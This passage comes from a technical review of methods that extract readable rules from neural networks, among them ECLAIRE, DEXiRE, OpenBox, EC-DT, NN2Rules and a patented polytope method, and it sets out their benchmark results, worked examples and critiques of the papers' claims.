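| MiniBooNE | 86.4 / 84.2 | 87.3 / 85.2 | 94.6 / 91.4 | 94.1 / 91.5 |
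| Letters | 4.1 / 4.1 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 55.7 / 55.7 | 60.3 / 60.8 |

The sizes differed much more. These are average numbers of rules, with the average number of conditions per rule in brackets:

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 9,150 (4.8) | 3,337 (4.5) | 87 (3.0) | 1 (0) |
| ER status | 4,141 (5.5) | 1,573 (5.4) | 48 (2.8) | 22 (3.3) |
| Tumour type | 599 (7.8) | 71 (5.0) | 30 (2.5) | 13 (2.8) |
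| MAGIC | 5,143 (5.4) | 3,617 (5.4) | 396 (3.8) | 58 (3.6) |
| MiniBooNE | 263 (4.4) | 1,183 (5.2) | 1,485 (5.8) | 151 (6.0) |
| Letters | 16,203 (10.1) | 13,144 (10.1) | 1,219 (5.4) | 468 (7.5) |

Time and memory, on a 2016 laptop, were as follows:

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | PedC5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 391 s, 20.4 GB | 116 s, 0.8 GB | 4 s, 0.5 GB | 0.2 s, 0.3 GB |
| ER status | 329 s, 13.3 GB | 155 s, 7.3 GB | 61 s, 9.5 GB | 21 s, 1.7 GB |
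| Tumour type | 523 s, 1.8 GB | 129 s, 11.7 GB | 54 s, 4.8 GB | 17 s, 0.3 GB |
| MAGIC | 708 s, 11.7 GB | 356 s, 8.5 GB | 58 s, 1.3 GB | 3 s, 0.9 GB |
| MiniBooNE | 3,983 s, 22.4 GB | 2,981 s, 20.0 GB | 2,931 s, 3.6 GB | 87 s, 17.6 GB |
| Letters | 2,849 s, 46.1 GB | 1,577 s, 37.9 GB | 473 s, 2.8 GB | 5 s, 1.5 GB |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on the two older methods, DeepRED and REM-D. They produce fewer rules than ECLAIRE on MiniBooNE only because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to stop growing the trees early to keep the runs within six hours. On Letters, they do no better than picking one of the 26 letters at random. On XOR, many of their rules depend on irrelevant features, whereas ECLAIRE's rarely do.

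ECLAIRE's results are also more stable. On XOR, the standard deviation of the number of rules was 16 for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED. Shams and colleagues had seen similar variation with REM-D and suspected that some trained networks are easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to the substitution. A slight change in the training data can change a tree a lot, and combining the rules from several trees multiplies the differences. The second explanation seems better, since ECLAIRE varied far less on the same tasks.

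For every method, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several limits on tree growth and reported the rule set that did best on the test data, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. They also report an accuracy of 97.9 percent for the MiniBooNE network, which looks like a mistake. ECLAIRE's rules matched the network on 94.6 percent of inputs, so they would be at least 92.5 percent accurate if the 97.9 percent figure were correct, but they were 91.4 percent accurate.

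### DEXiRE: turning units into switches

Contreras, Marini and colleagues (2022), in *A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization*, simplified the hidden layers before extracting rules. DEXiRE copies the network, changes the copy's hidden units to output only −1 or 1, and trains the copy a little more to recover the lost accuracy. KT had treated sigmoid units as switches and accepted the resulting errors.

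The method then finds the units in each layer whose values are most typical of each class, and writes rules in terms of those units. Finally, it describes the units in the first hidden layer by thresholds on the input features and substitutes these descriptions into the rules. A coverage threshold removes rules that apply to too few examples.

On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, DEXiRE found that one unit in the second hidden layer separated benign from malignant tumours, and that two units in the first layer were enough to describe it. The final rules used two features, with scaled values:

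- if concave_points_worst > 0.388 or perimeter_mean > 0.4003, then malignant;
- if concave_points_worst ≤ 0.388 and perimeter_mean ≤ 0.4003, then benign.

Every tumour meets exactly one of these. ECLAIRE's rules for the same dataset were just as short, but they could conflict. They classed a tumour as malignant if concave_points_worst was above 0.388 or perimeter_worst was above 0.2355, and as benign if either value was at or below its threshold. A tumour with only one value above its threshold therefore meets the conditions for both classes.

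Contreras and colleagues compared the two methods on six small datasets. Size here means the number of conditions in the whole rule set:

| Dataset | DEXiRE fidelity | ECLAIRE fidelity | DEXiRE size | ECLAIRE size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 90% | 93% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Banknotes | 95% | 95% | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 86% | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Iris flowers | 90% or 95% | 89% | 4.0 | 5.6 |
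| Wine | 87% | 84% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 43% | 81% | 37.6 | 81.0 |

Contreras and colleagues give both figures for iris flowers. The result for digits uses the default coverage threshold of 60 percent. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent raised fidelity to 79 percent with 44.8 conditions, still far fewer than in ECLAIRE's rules. DEXiRE was also faster, taking about half a second on digits compared with nine seconds for ECLAIRE. But the largest dataset had only 1,797 examples, and Contreras and colleagues did not compare DEXiRE with a tree fitted to inputs and outputs, so their results cannot show whether using the hidden layers helped.

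### xDNN(ASP): keeping the layers apart

Substitution multiplies the rules, so another way to keep their number down is to skip it. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) grows trees from layer to layer much as DeepRED does, but leaves the rules for each layer as they are. The output is an answer set program, a list of logical rules from which solver software works out what follows. A rule can include a condition such as "not p", which holds when nothing in the program establishes p.

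Their example is a network that computes XOR from two inputs, each 0 or 1, with hidden layers of four and two units. The extracted program has six rules. Rounded and in plain words, they are:

- if unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.37, then class 0;
- if nothing shows that unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.37, then class 1;
- if unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.22, then unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.37;
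- if unit 1 in layer 1 is above 0.75, then unit 0 in layer 2 is at most −0.37;
- if both inputs are 0, then unit 1 in layer 1 is at most 0.22;
- if both inputs are 1, then unit 1 in layer 1 is above 0.75.

The network outputs 0 when the inputs are equal, and the program shows which units the network uses to detect this. The program grows in proportion to the size of the network. However, no single rule connects the inputs to a class, so a reader has to follow a chain of rules. Trieu and Son concede that a large program may be hard to inspect by eye.

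xDNN(ASP) was tested on data like ECLAIRE's XOR task, with 1,000 examples and ten features. The five networks were between 95.1 and 96.3 percent accurate, and the programs extracted from them were between 92.6 and 94 percent accurate. On one of the networks, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from about 65 to 99.5 percent depending on how the data were split, while xDNN(ASP)'s accuracy varied less. But all five networks had a single hidden layer, so the experiment doesn't show how errors build up over several layers.

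Trieu and Son also use "fidelity" in an unusual way, to mean the accuracy of the rules as a percentage of the network's accuracy. Their best program is 94 percent accurate and the network is 95.2 percent accurate, which gives a fidelity of 98.7 percent. The program could agree with the network on anywhere from 89.2 to 98.8 percent of inputs, depending on how often they make mistakes on the same ones.

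On a harder task that combined three features, the networks were 90.3 to 92.3 percent accurate and the programs 80.7 to 83.4 percent. For this task, Trieu and Son used the program to count how often each hidden unit appeared in conclusions and conditions. In a network with 128 hidden units, only a few mattered much. They trained a new network with 10 units, which was just as accurate. A network with 16 units had also done almost as well, so trying smaller networks would also have shown that a small one was enough.

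### Whether the hidden layers help

The argument for looking inside the network is that its layers already compute useful intermediate steps, which a tree fitted only to inputs and outputs has to learn again. The ECLAIRE tables support this only weakly. On the five tasks other than XOR, DeepRED and REM-D did worse than PedC5.0 on four and about equally well on the fifth. ECLAIRE's fidelity was higher than PedC5.0's by 1.7 points on ER status, 0.1 on tumour type, 2.0 on MAGIC and 0.5 on MiniBooNE, and lower by 4.6 on Letters. ECLAIRE also produced two to ten times as many rules as PedC5.0 and took three to a hundred times as long.

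The choice of tree-learning program can matter far more. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another standard program, the pedagogical baseline's fidelity on Letters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 percent, with 1,094 rules. ECLAIRE with CART reached 85.3 percent with 3,706 rules. *Bern2Edge* (2026) uses no trees and derives its candidate rules from the shapes of the units' learned activation functions.

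Even ECLAIRE's small gains may not come from the hidden layers. Its final rule set combines rules from many trees by voting, which is often more accurate than using a single tree. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare it to a random forest, which also combines trees by voting. When they let ECLAIRE treat the input features as another layer, fidelity on Letters with CART rose to 88.8 percent. They did not test a fairer baseline, which would be a vote among several trees fitted to inputs and outputs, with the same total number of rules.

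XOR is the only task where ECLAIRE won by a wide margin, 91.4 percent against 53.0. Neither of the two relevant features predicts the answer by itself, so a program that chooses one feature at a time has no good basis for choosing the first. But the margin is partly due to the settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had switched on a C5.0 option that discards seemingly unimportant features in advance, which on such a task risks discarding the relevant ones. Trieu and Son fitted an ordinary decision tree to the same kind of data and reached 84.4 percent accuracy. On their three-feature task the tree reached only 52.3 percent, so the hidden layers seem to help when the answer depends on a combination of several features.

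DeepRED's success on parity depended on a network built by hand. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained fully connected networks with the same number of units on parity. DeepRED's rules for these networks were never more than 50 percent accurate on unseen inputs. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where the rules depended on most of the inputs. The later layers lacked the simple steps that had made extraction easy in the hand-built network.

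González and colleagues then tested 20 logical functions, including parity. They trained each network until it was correct on every possible input, and gave DeepRED and C4.5 between 10 and 50 percent of the inputs to learn from. DeepRED's rules were not significantly more accurate on the remaining inputs than C4.5's. But when the researchers first removed as many connections as they could, retraining the network as they went, DeepRED beat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions with a quarter of the inputs. Hidden layers can therefore help, but mainly in networks whose layers compute simple steps, and ordinary training does not reliably produce such networks. The rules extracted this way also describe the retrained network rather than the original.

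Scale is also a problem. According to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), layer-by-layer methods typically work only on very small networks because the search grows exponentially with the number of features. ECLAIRE is an exception because it runs in polynomial time, but the deepest network in its tests had only 248 hidden units. All of these methods also learn their rules from a sample of inputs, so the rules may be wrong on other inputs, even though a ReLU network can in principle be converted into rules exactly.

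## ReLU networks written out as exact linear rules, 2018 to 2022

Converting a ReLU network into exact rules takes no sample of inputs, only arithmetic on its weights.

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches on or off, the logits are weighted sums of the input features, because each layer only takes weighted sums of the previous layer's weighted sums. The network's nonlinearity comes entirely from units switching. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) describes this fact as widely known. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) used it in a method called OpenBox, which lists a network's linear formulas and the inputs to which each one applies.

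### One formula for each on-off pattern

The states of all the hidden units for one input make up its on-off pattern. Given a pattern, OpenBox combines the layers one at a time. Let Wₖ be the weights leading into layer k, bₖ the constants added to its sums, and zₖ the sums themselves, before ReLU. Let Dₖ be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit in layer k that is on, and zeros everywhere else. For this pattern, ReLU(zₖ) is simply Dₖzₖ. If zₖ = Aₖx + cₖ for an input x, then the next layer has the same form, with

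A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁

Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ

cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁

At the last layer, A and c give the logits directly from the input. Multiplying by Dₖ removes the units that are off. Chu and colleagues state the recursion for any activation function made of straight segments. Each segment's slope replaces the 0 or 1 in Dₖ, and its intercept adds another constant.

The recursion also shows which inputs share a pattern. A unit is on when its sum is above zero and off when its sum is at most zero. The formula for zₖ depends only on the states of earlier layers, so once the pattern is fixed, every sum is a linear function of the input and every condition selects one side of a hyperplane. The inputs that meet all the conditions form a convex polytope, which is one linear piece of the network. The boundary of a unit in a deep layer is flat inside each piece of the layers before it and can change direction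 at the edges. Oblique conditions, which NeuroLinear limited to a single hidden layer, therefore extend to deeper networks.

Inside a piece, class i has the highest logit where its linear formula exceeds those of all other classes, which adds one linear condition for each other class. A ReLU network with N hidden units and C classes is therefore equivalent to a finite set of oblique rules, each with at most N + C − 1 conditions.

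### A slanted strip

Take a network with two features and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Its score is 1 minus the sum of the two units, and the output is "positive" when the score is above zero. Two units have four conceivable patterns:

| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Inputs | Score | Positive when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ < 1 |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − x₁ < 1 |
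| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 1 | always |
| on | on | none | | |

The recursion gives the same formulas. W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), W₂ is (−1, −1) and b₂ is 1. With only the first unit on, W₂D₁ is (−1, 0), so A₂ is (−1, 1) and the score is −x₁ + x₂ + 1. The two units can't both be on, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

The three patterns that occur give three rules for the positive class, which merge into the single rule that x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 1. The positive inputs therefore fill a strip along the diagonal. The line x₁ = x₂, where both units switch, is not a boundary in the merged rule because the output is positive on both sides of it. The negative class still needs two rules, one for each side of the strip.

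Axis-aligned rules can only approximate the strip. A box fits inside it only if its width and height add up to at most 2, so the largest box is a unit square. On the square where both features run from 0 to 10, the strip has an area of 19. Ten unit squares along the diagonal cover 10 of that, or 53 percent, and leave 18 triangular gaps. Putting the largest box that fits in each gap raises coverage to 76 percent with 28 boxes, and another round raises it to 88 percent with 64. Each round halves the uncovered area and doubles the number of new boxes, so no finite number of boxes covers the whole strip. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) describes the pieces of a ReLU network as "shards as opposed to boxes".

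### OpenBox on clothing images

OpenBox covers only the patterns that occur when it runs the training inputs through the network. Whenever a new pattern occurs, it adds the pattern's formula and conditions to the list. It then removes any condition whose hyperplane does not touch the piece. The running time grows linearly with the number of training inputs and the number of features.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 artificial points in a plane and on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. Each pair had 8,000 training images. They also trained a second version of each network under a constraint that keeps the weights non-negative and pushes many to zero.

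| Task | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Patterns seen | Patterns seen with sparse, non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 4, 16, 2 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 8, 2 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 8, 2 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

The numbers are small partly because the state of a unit depends heavily on the units in earlier layers. Geometry also limits the number in the artificial task, because four lines can divide a plane into at most 11 regions, fewer than the 16 conceivable on-off patterns of four units. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) gives an example with six hidden units that has 22 regions, compared with 64 conceivable patterns.

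With 784 pixels, however, the first layer can produce all 256 patterns, because eight hyperplanes can divide a 784-dimensional space into 256 regions. The 78 and 23 patterns are only those that the training images produced. The listed formulas are exact for the patterns they cover, but a new image may have a different pattern, and OpenBox then needs the original network to compute the missing formula.

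Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many variations of an input, runs them through the network and fits a simple linear formula to the results. LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so the comparison used 600 images from each pair. OpenBox reproduced the network's probability for every image. LIME's formulas were slightly off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, where they gave some probabilities below 0 or above 1.

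Chu and colleagues also compared each image's explanation with that of the most similar other image. With OpenBox, the two sets of weights pointed in exactly the same direction for about half the images, because images in the same piece share a formula. LIME's explanations agreed less. In a third test, they blacked out the pixels with the largest weights, which changed the network's output more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME.

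OpenBox was certain to be more exact than LIME because it uses the network's weights, while LIME can only query the network. The pixel test is more informative because it shows that LIME's approximation errors matter in practice, especially for boots and bags, where nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and small variations of an image revealed little.

### What sparse weights changed

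The constraint on the weights barely reduced accuracy. On test images of coats and pullovers, the constrained network scored 86.7 percent and the ordinary one 86.8 percent. On boots and bags, both scored 99.9 percent. When Chu and colleagues drew the formulas' weights as images, the ordinary network's weights for coats and pullovers looked cluttered, while the constrained network's weights highlighted the collar and breast of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover. They judged this by eye and did not test it on other people.

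The images helped explain some errors. The constrained network classified one coat with a mosaic pattern as a pullover because the pattern overlapped with more of the pixels that counted towards "pullover". It mistook a bag for an ankle boot because the bag filled the places where a boot has its ankle and heel.

The constraint also left very few pieces in use. For boots and bags, 7,988 of the 8,000 training images fell in one piece, which had two boundaries, so the network was in effect a single linear formula. For coats and pullovers, one piece contained 7,874 images, and its formula classified 89.4 percent of them correctly. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network works by "divide and conquer", setting aside a few awkward images so that a linear formula can separate the rest.

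Their figures do not quite support this. Logistic regression, which fits one linear formula to all the images, classified 84.7 percent of the training set correctly. Even if all 126 images outside the main piece were among its errors, leaving them out would raise that to only 86.1 percent. The network's main formula alone is right on at least 88 percent of the whole training set. Most of the network's advantage therefore comes from having a better linear formula than logistic regression's, rather than from setting images aside. This would have been hard to discover without the exact formulas.

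### EC-DT: the whole network as a tree

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, introduced EC-DT, which writes out every activation pattern instead of only those in the data. It builds a decision tree with one level for each hidden unit. The top levels test whether the weighted sums in the first hidden layer are above zero. Lower levels test units in later layers, and EC-DT recursively expresses their sums in terms of the input features, given the answers higher up the path. A network with n hidden units becomes a tree of depth n, as *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) notes for a similar algorithm. Each path represents one pattern and ends in that pattern's linear formula.

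For the strip network, the tree first tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0 and then whether x₂ − x₁ > 0. It has four paths, and EC-DT deletes the path on which both tests are true, because the two differences cannot both be positive. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind.

Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. For comparison, they fitted C5.0 trees to the networks' inputs and outputs. EC-DT's fidelity was 100 percent on every task. These are some of the averages:

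| Task | EC-DT rules | Conditions per rule | C5.0 rules | Conditions per rule | C5.0 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points near a circular arc | 13 | 11 | 39 | 1.9 | 97.5% |
| Skin colours | 29 | 11 | 48 | 2.6 | 91.9% |
| Room occupancy | 14 | 11 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 99.95% |
| Balance scale | 20 | 10 | 19 | 2.9 | 84.6% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 110 | 11 | 86 | 6.7 | 84.9% |
| Driving simulated sheep | 282 | 9 | 1,098 | 5.3 | 92.7% |

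On tasks with slanted or curved boundaries, EC-DT often needs fewer rules than C5.0 and is more faithful to the network. On room occupancy, where a single threshold nearly separates the classes, EC-DT's tree is much longer and gains 0.05 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues counted rules after pruning the trees and measured fidelity on test data or random inputs. The guarantee of fidelity for every possible input applies only to the unpruned tree.

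The exact rules are hard to read even with three features. A C5.0 rule classifies a colour as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. An EC-DT rule for the same task has eleven conditions, such as −0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23. With the weights as printed, no colour meets all eleven, because three of the conditions together require red to be below 46, while two require it to be above 101. The cause is probably rounding, which can shift a sum by almost 4 when three weights are rounded to two decimals and the features go up to 255. Few readers would notice the contradiction, and rounding the weights to make a rule readable also makes it inexact.

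Nguyen and colleagues also offer a compromise, Extended C-Net, which fits a C5.0 tree to the last hidden layer and uses the network's weights to convert the tree's conditions into oblique ones. It produced only 8 rules for skin colours, with about five conditions each, but its fidelity was 92.6 percent, hardly better than C5.0's.

EC-DT's running time rises steeply with the number of hidden units but does not depend on the amount of data. For networks trained on HIGGS, building the full tree took 1.94 seconds with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes with 20 and about 24 days with 30. Every ten additional units multiplied the time by roughly 1,000, as expected when each unit doubles the number of paths. At that rate, 40 units would take more than 60 years. A single input has only one activation pattern, so extracting its rule took 0.0035 seconds on average, less than LIME needed.

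*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents RENTT, which grows the same kind of tree but, like OpenBox, builds only the parts that the available inputs reach. From measurements on smaller networks, Monke, Fresz and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take between 3 and 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. RENTT also shares OpenBox's limitation, since an input with a new pattern has no path through the tree.

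### NN2Rules: exact rules without weighted sums

Exact rules do not need weighted sums if every feature has a fixed list of possible values. The number of possible inputs is then finite, and a slanted boundary only separates some combinations of values from others. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) uses this to produce rules with conditions such as "colour = red".

Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). NN2Rules starts with the first hidden layer. Like KT, it searches for combinations of values that guarantee that a unit is on or off, but it also keeps the linear formula for the unit's output. In the next layer, it combines the rules of the incoming units, adds up their formulas and searches again. The result for the tomato network is:

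- if the colour is red and the size is medium, then ripe;
- if the colour is red and the size is big, then ripe;
- otherwise, not ripe.

Combining rules from many units could cause the same combinatorial explosion as in DeepRED. NN2Rules limits it by always listing the features in the same order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and their combination is the longer one. With p units and n rules each, the work grows only slightly faster than pn, instead of as n^p. However, the fixed order splits general rules into more specific ones, because a rule about the last feature has to specify all the others too.

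Lal and Mithal tested the method on networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They counted only the rules for the positive class, and also made a shorter list by dropping rules that no training example met:

| Task | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
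| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The full lists have 100 percent fidelity, but they can be very long. For the income task, the list of rules is seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 different positive examples in the training data would be. Lal and Mithal report no run times.

For cars, a simplified version of TREPAN had slightly higher fidelity than the shorter lists, at 95.1 percent. The shorter lists differ most from the exact rules on inputs that the network misclassifies. They matched the network on only 53 percent of these test inputs for nursery admission and 54 percent for cars, although the network made few errors on either task. Dropping rarely used rules therefore does the most harm when the goal is to explain why a network fails.

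### Whether an exact description is an explanation

An exact description and the weights both fully specify how a network classifies inputs. The description counts as an explanation only if it is easier to understand than the weights, which is not the case for most networks.

One obstacle is the number of pieces, which each additional layer can multiply by folding the space again. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* cites a 2014 formula for how many pieces networks can have. By that formula, a network with two features and three hidden layers of ten units can have more than 34,000 pieces, and each further layer of ten multiplies that number by 25. Listing only the pieces that occur in the data keeps the list manageable for small networks, but with enough units nearly every input may have its own pattern, in which case the rules would be a list of individual cases.

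The individual rules are just as much of a problem, because a single rule can be larger than the network it comes from. The network for boots and bags has 6,292 weights. Before OpenBox removes redundant conditions, one of its rules has ten conditions for the hidden units and one for the class. Each condition uses a weighted sum of 784 pixels, so the rule has 8,624 weights.

Monke and colleagues concede that their exact trees are "too complex to understand", and summarise them by the importance of each feature. For a single piece this loses little, because the weights in the piece's formula show how much each feature affects the score. But they measure a feature's effect on the whole network by averaging its weights over all the pieces. In the strip network, x₁ has a weight of −1 in one piece and 1 in the other, and x₂ the reverse, so both averages are zero even though the output depends only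 on these two features. Their other measure averages the size of each feature's contribution regardless of sign. This avoids the problem, but it can't show that the output depends on the difference between x₁ and x₂, which the merged rule shows in one line.

The exact approach produces explanations in some cases where few linear pieces matter or only one is of interest. It quickly gives the correct formula for any one input, and it can show that a network is simpler than it looks, as with the constrained network for boots and bags. Monke and colleagues likewise found that some of their networks had become purely linear.

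Elsewhere, most conditions in an exact rule specify which piece an input is in and have little to do with its class. Neighbouring pieces often give the same output, as they do on either side of the line x₁ = x₂ in the strip. A rule that kept only the boundaries where the class changes would be much shorter, but choosing only a few of them generally makes the rule inexact.

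## One rule built around one input from sampled boundaries, 2020 to 2021

In *Methods, Systems, and Media for Deep Neural Network Interpretation via Rule Extraction*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2022) build a rule around a single input, the seed, and accept some errors to keep the rule short. They look for a few hyperplanes that enclose the seed and as many other inputs of its class as possible, while keeping out inputs of other classes.

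Cho Ho Lam, Lingyang Chu, Lanjun Wang and Yong Zhang described the method in a US patent application filed on 30 October 2020. Chu and Wang had earlier worked on OpenBox. According to Patent Leaderboard's page *Lingyang CHU*, the patent office granted the patent on 30 August 2022 as number 11,429,815, under Huawei's name. US patents last up to 20 years from filing, so this one could run until October 2040 if the owner keeps paying the fees. The grant means that the examiners considered the method new, but it is not evidence that the method works well.

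Lam and colleagues published a second version at the 2021 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), in the paper where they divide an image network into ψ and G. The two versions choose hyperplanes from a set of candidates in nearly the same way, but they obtain the candidates differently.

In the application, Lam and colleagues complain that LIME and similar methods explain one image at a time and return one explanation even when several factors contributed. A polytope could help with both problems because it can cover many images, and each of its hyperplanes may correspond to a different factor.

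### From two inputs to one hyperplane

Both versions split the network into a front part (ψ) and a tail (G). The patent version finds its candidates as follows.

1. It runs a set of samples, such as the training data, through the network and labels each with the network's own answer. A photograph of a dog that the network takes for a cat counts as a cat, because the rule has to describe the network.
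2. It takes one sample as the seed and randomly picks K contrasting samples, which the network puts in other classes. The user sets K, which limits how many hyperplanes the rule can have.
3. For each contrasting sample, it searches the straight line between that sample's feature maps and the seed's for a point where two classes nearly tie. Call the two ends x_neg and x_pos. The method computes the point s = (1 − r)·x_neg + r·x_pos, which is the midpoint if r is 0.5, and runs the tail on it. If s gets the seed's class, s replaces x_pos, and otherwise it replaces x_neg. The search stops when the two highest logits at s differ by less than a small number e and s has the seed's class.
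4. It computes a hyperplane from the gap g, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The gradient W of the gap at s lists how fast g changes with each value in the feature maps. With b = g(s) − W·s, the hyperplane is the set of points v where W·v + b = 0.
5. It labels the hyperplane with the class that has the second-highest logit at s, which is the class on the other side.

The formula in step 4 is a linear approximation. Near s, the gap is about g(s) + W·(v − s), which equals W·v + b. The hyperplane is the set of points v where this approximation equals zero.

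The search takes little compute because it runs only the tail. With r at 0.5, each step halves the line, so ten steps shorten it about a thousandfold. The search finds one crossing even if the line crosses the boundary several times. With more than two classes, the label in step 5 can differ from the contrasting sample's class. For example, a line from a healthy retina to one with a certain disease may first enter the region of another disease, and the search may stop at that border.

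Lam and colleagues also allow raw inputs in place of feature maps, and the network can be any kind that takes numbers and gives each class a score. They add that the method can be used on a network that is still being fine-tuned, since none of the steps requires training to be finished.

The resulting conditions are oblique and very large. In VGG-19, the network in the ICCV experiments, the last convolutional layer turns a standard 224-by-224 photograph into 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 values, and each hyperplane has a weight for every value. Both versions show people each hyperplane as a heat map.

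### What happens without the search

The conference version skips step 3 and takes the gradient directly at the feature maps of reference images, an unlabelled collection used as the samples. A small example shows that a hyperplane found this way is not always a linear boundary of the network, although Lam and colleagues write that each one "is exactly a linear boundary".

Suppose a feature map is a single number t and there are two classes, A and B. A's logit minus B's is

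2 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

This equals 2 when t is negative, 2 − t when t is between 0 and 1, and 3 − 2t when t is above 1. It is zero only at t = 1.5, so the network outputs A below 1.5 and B above it.

For a reference image at t = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and falls by 1 for each unit of t. Extending that line gives a boundary at t = 2, which is wrong. At t = −1 the difference is flat, so extending the line gives no boundary. At t = 3 the slope is −2, and extending the line gives the correct boundary, t = 1.5.

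The search finds the right answer from the same starting point. Let the seed be at 0.5 and the contrasting sample at 3, with r = 0.5 and e = 0.1:

| Point s | A's logit minus B's | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | −0.5 | B |
| 1.125 | 0.75 | A |
| 1.4375 | 0.125 | A |
| 1.5938 | −0.1875 | B |
| 1.5156 | −0.0313 | B |
| 1.4766 | 0.0469 | A |

The fifth point is a near-tie but has the wrong class, so the search takes one more step. At the last point, W is −2 and b is 0.0469 + 2 × 1.4766 = 3, so the hyperplane is −2t + 3 = 0, or t = 1.5. The search stopped slightly short of the boundary, but the answer is exact because no unit switches between 1.4766 and 1.5.

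The claim in the ICCV paper relies on OpenBox's formulas for linear pieces. Setting the two highest logits of a piece equal defines a hyperplane, but that hyperplane may lie outside the piece, where other formulas apply, as t = 2 lies outside the piece from 0 to 1. The claim therefore holds only when the real boundary passes through the piece containing the reference image. The tail of VGG-19 has two layers of 4,096 ReLU units, and many of them could switch on or off between a typical photograph and the nearest boundary.

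This weakens the claim that a rule consists of the network's actual boundaries. In the conference version, a hyperplane usefully divides the space of feature maps but may not follow the network's boundary. The rules may still be accurate, since the method checks every candidate against the network's outputs for the reference images.

Hyperplanes from the search also match the network's boundary at most in part, because each can coincide with it only within one linear piece. Lam and colleagues say in the application that this overlap happens "sometimes", and that the hyperplane is typically an approximation for networks with smooth activation functions.

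The search finds real boundaries, but they may lie where there are no real images, because a point between two feature maps is a mixture that may not correspond to any photograph. Lam and colleagues criticise LIME for relying on altered images that don't resemble natural ones, and the same objection applies to their search. The conference version avoids this problem by using gradients at real images, but those gradients may point to boundaries that don't exist.

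Two smaller differences follow from where the gradients are taken. The patent version's search always ends on the seed's side of a boundary, so every hyperplane separates the seed's class from another. The conference version's reference images can belong to any class, so with four classes a gradient may describe the border between two classes, neither of which is the seed's. But the conference version's candidates don't depend on the seed, so one pool can serve for any number of rules, while the patent version needs a new set of searches for each seed.

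### Choosing a few hyperplanes

Most of the candidate hyperplanes are unnecessary, and each one may cut off some samples that the rule should cover. To choose among them, the patent version uses two tables of zeros and ones, A and B, to record which side of each hyperplane the samples are on. A has a row for each positive sample (one with the seed's class) and a column for each hyperplane. An entry is 1 if the sample is on the same side as the seed and 0 otherwise. B does the same for the negative samples, which have any other class. The rest of the procedure uses only these tables and no longer needs the network.

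A sample is inside a polytope if its row has a 1 in the column of every hyperplane that the polytope uses. For a set R of hyperplanes, let G_A(R) be the number of positives outside the polytope and G_B(R) the number of negatives outside. With H for the whole pool of candidates, the problem is:

minimise G_A(R), subject to G_B(R) = G_B(H)

In words, the rule should lose as few positives as possible while keeping out every negative that the whole pool could keep out.

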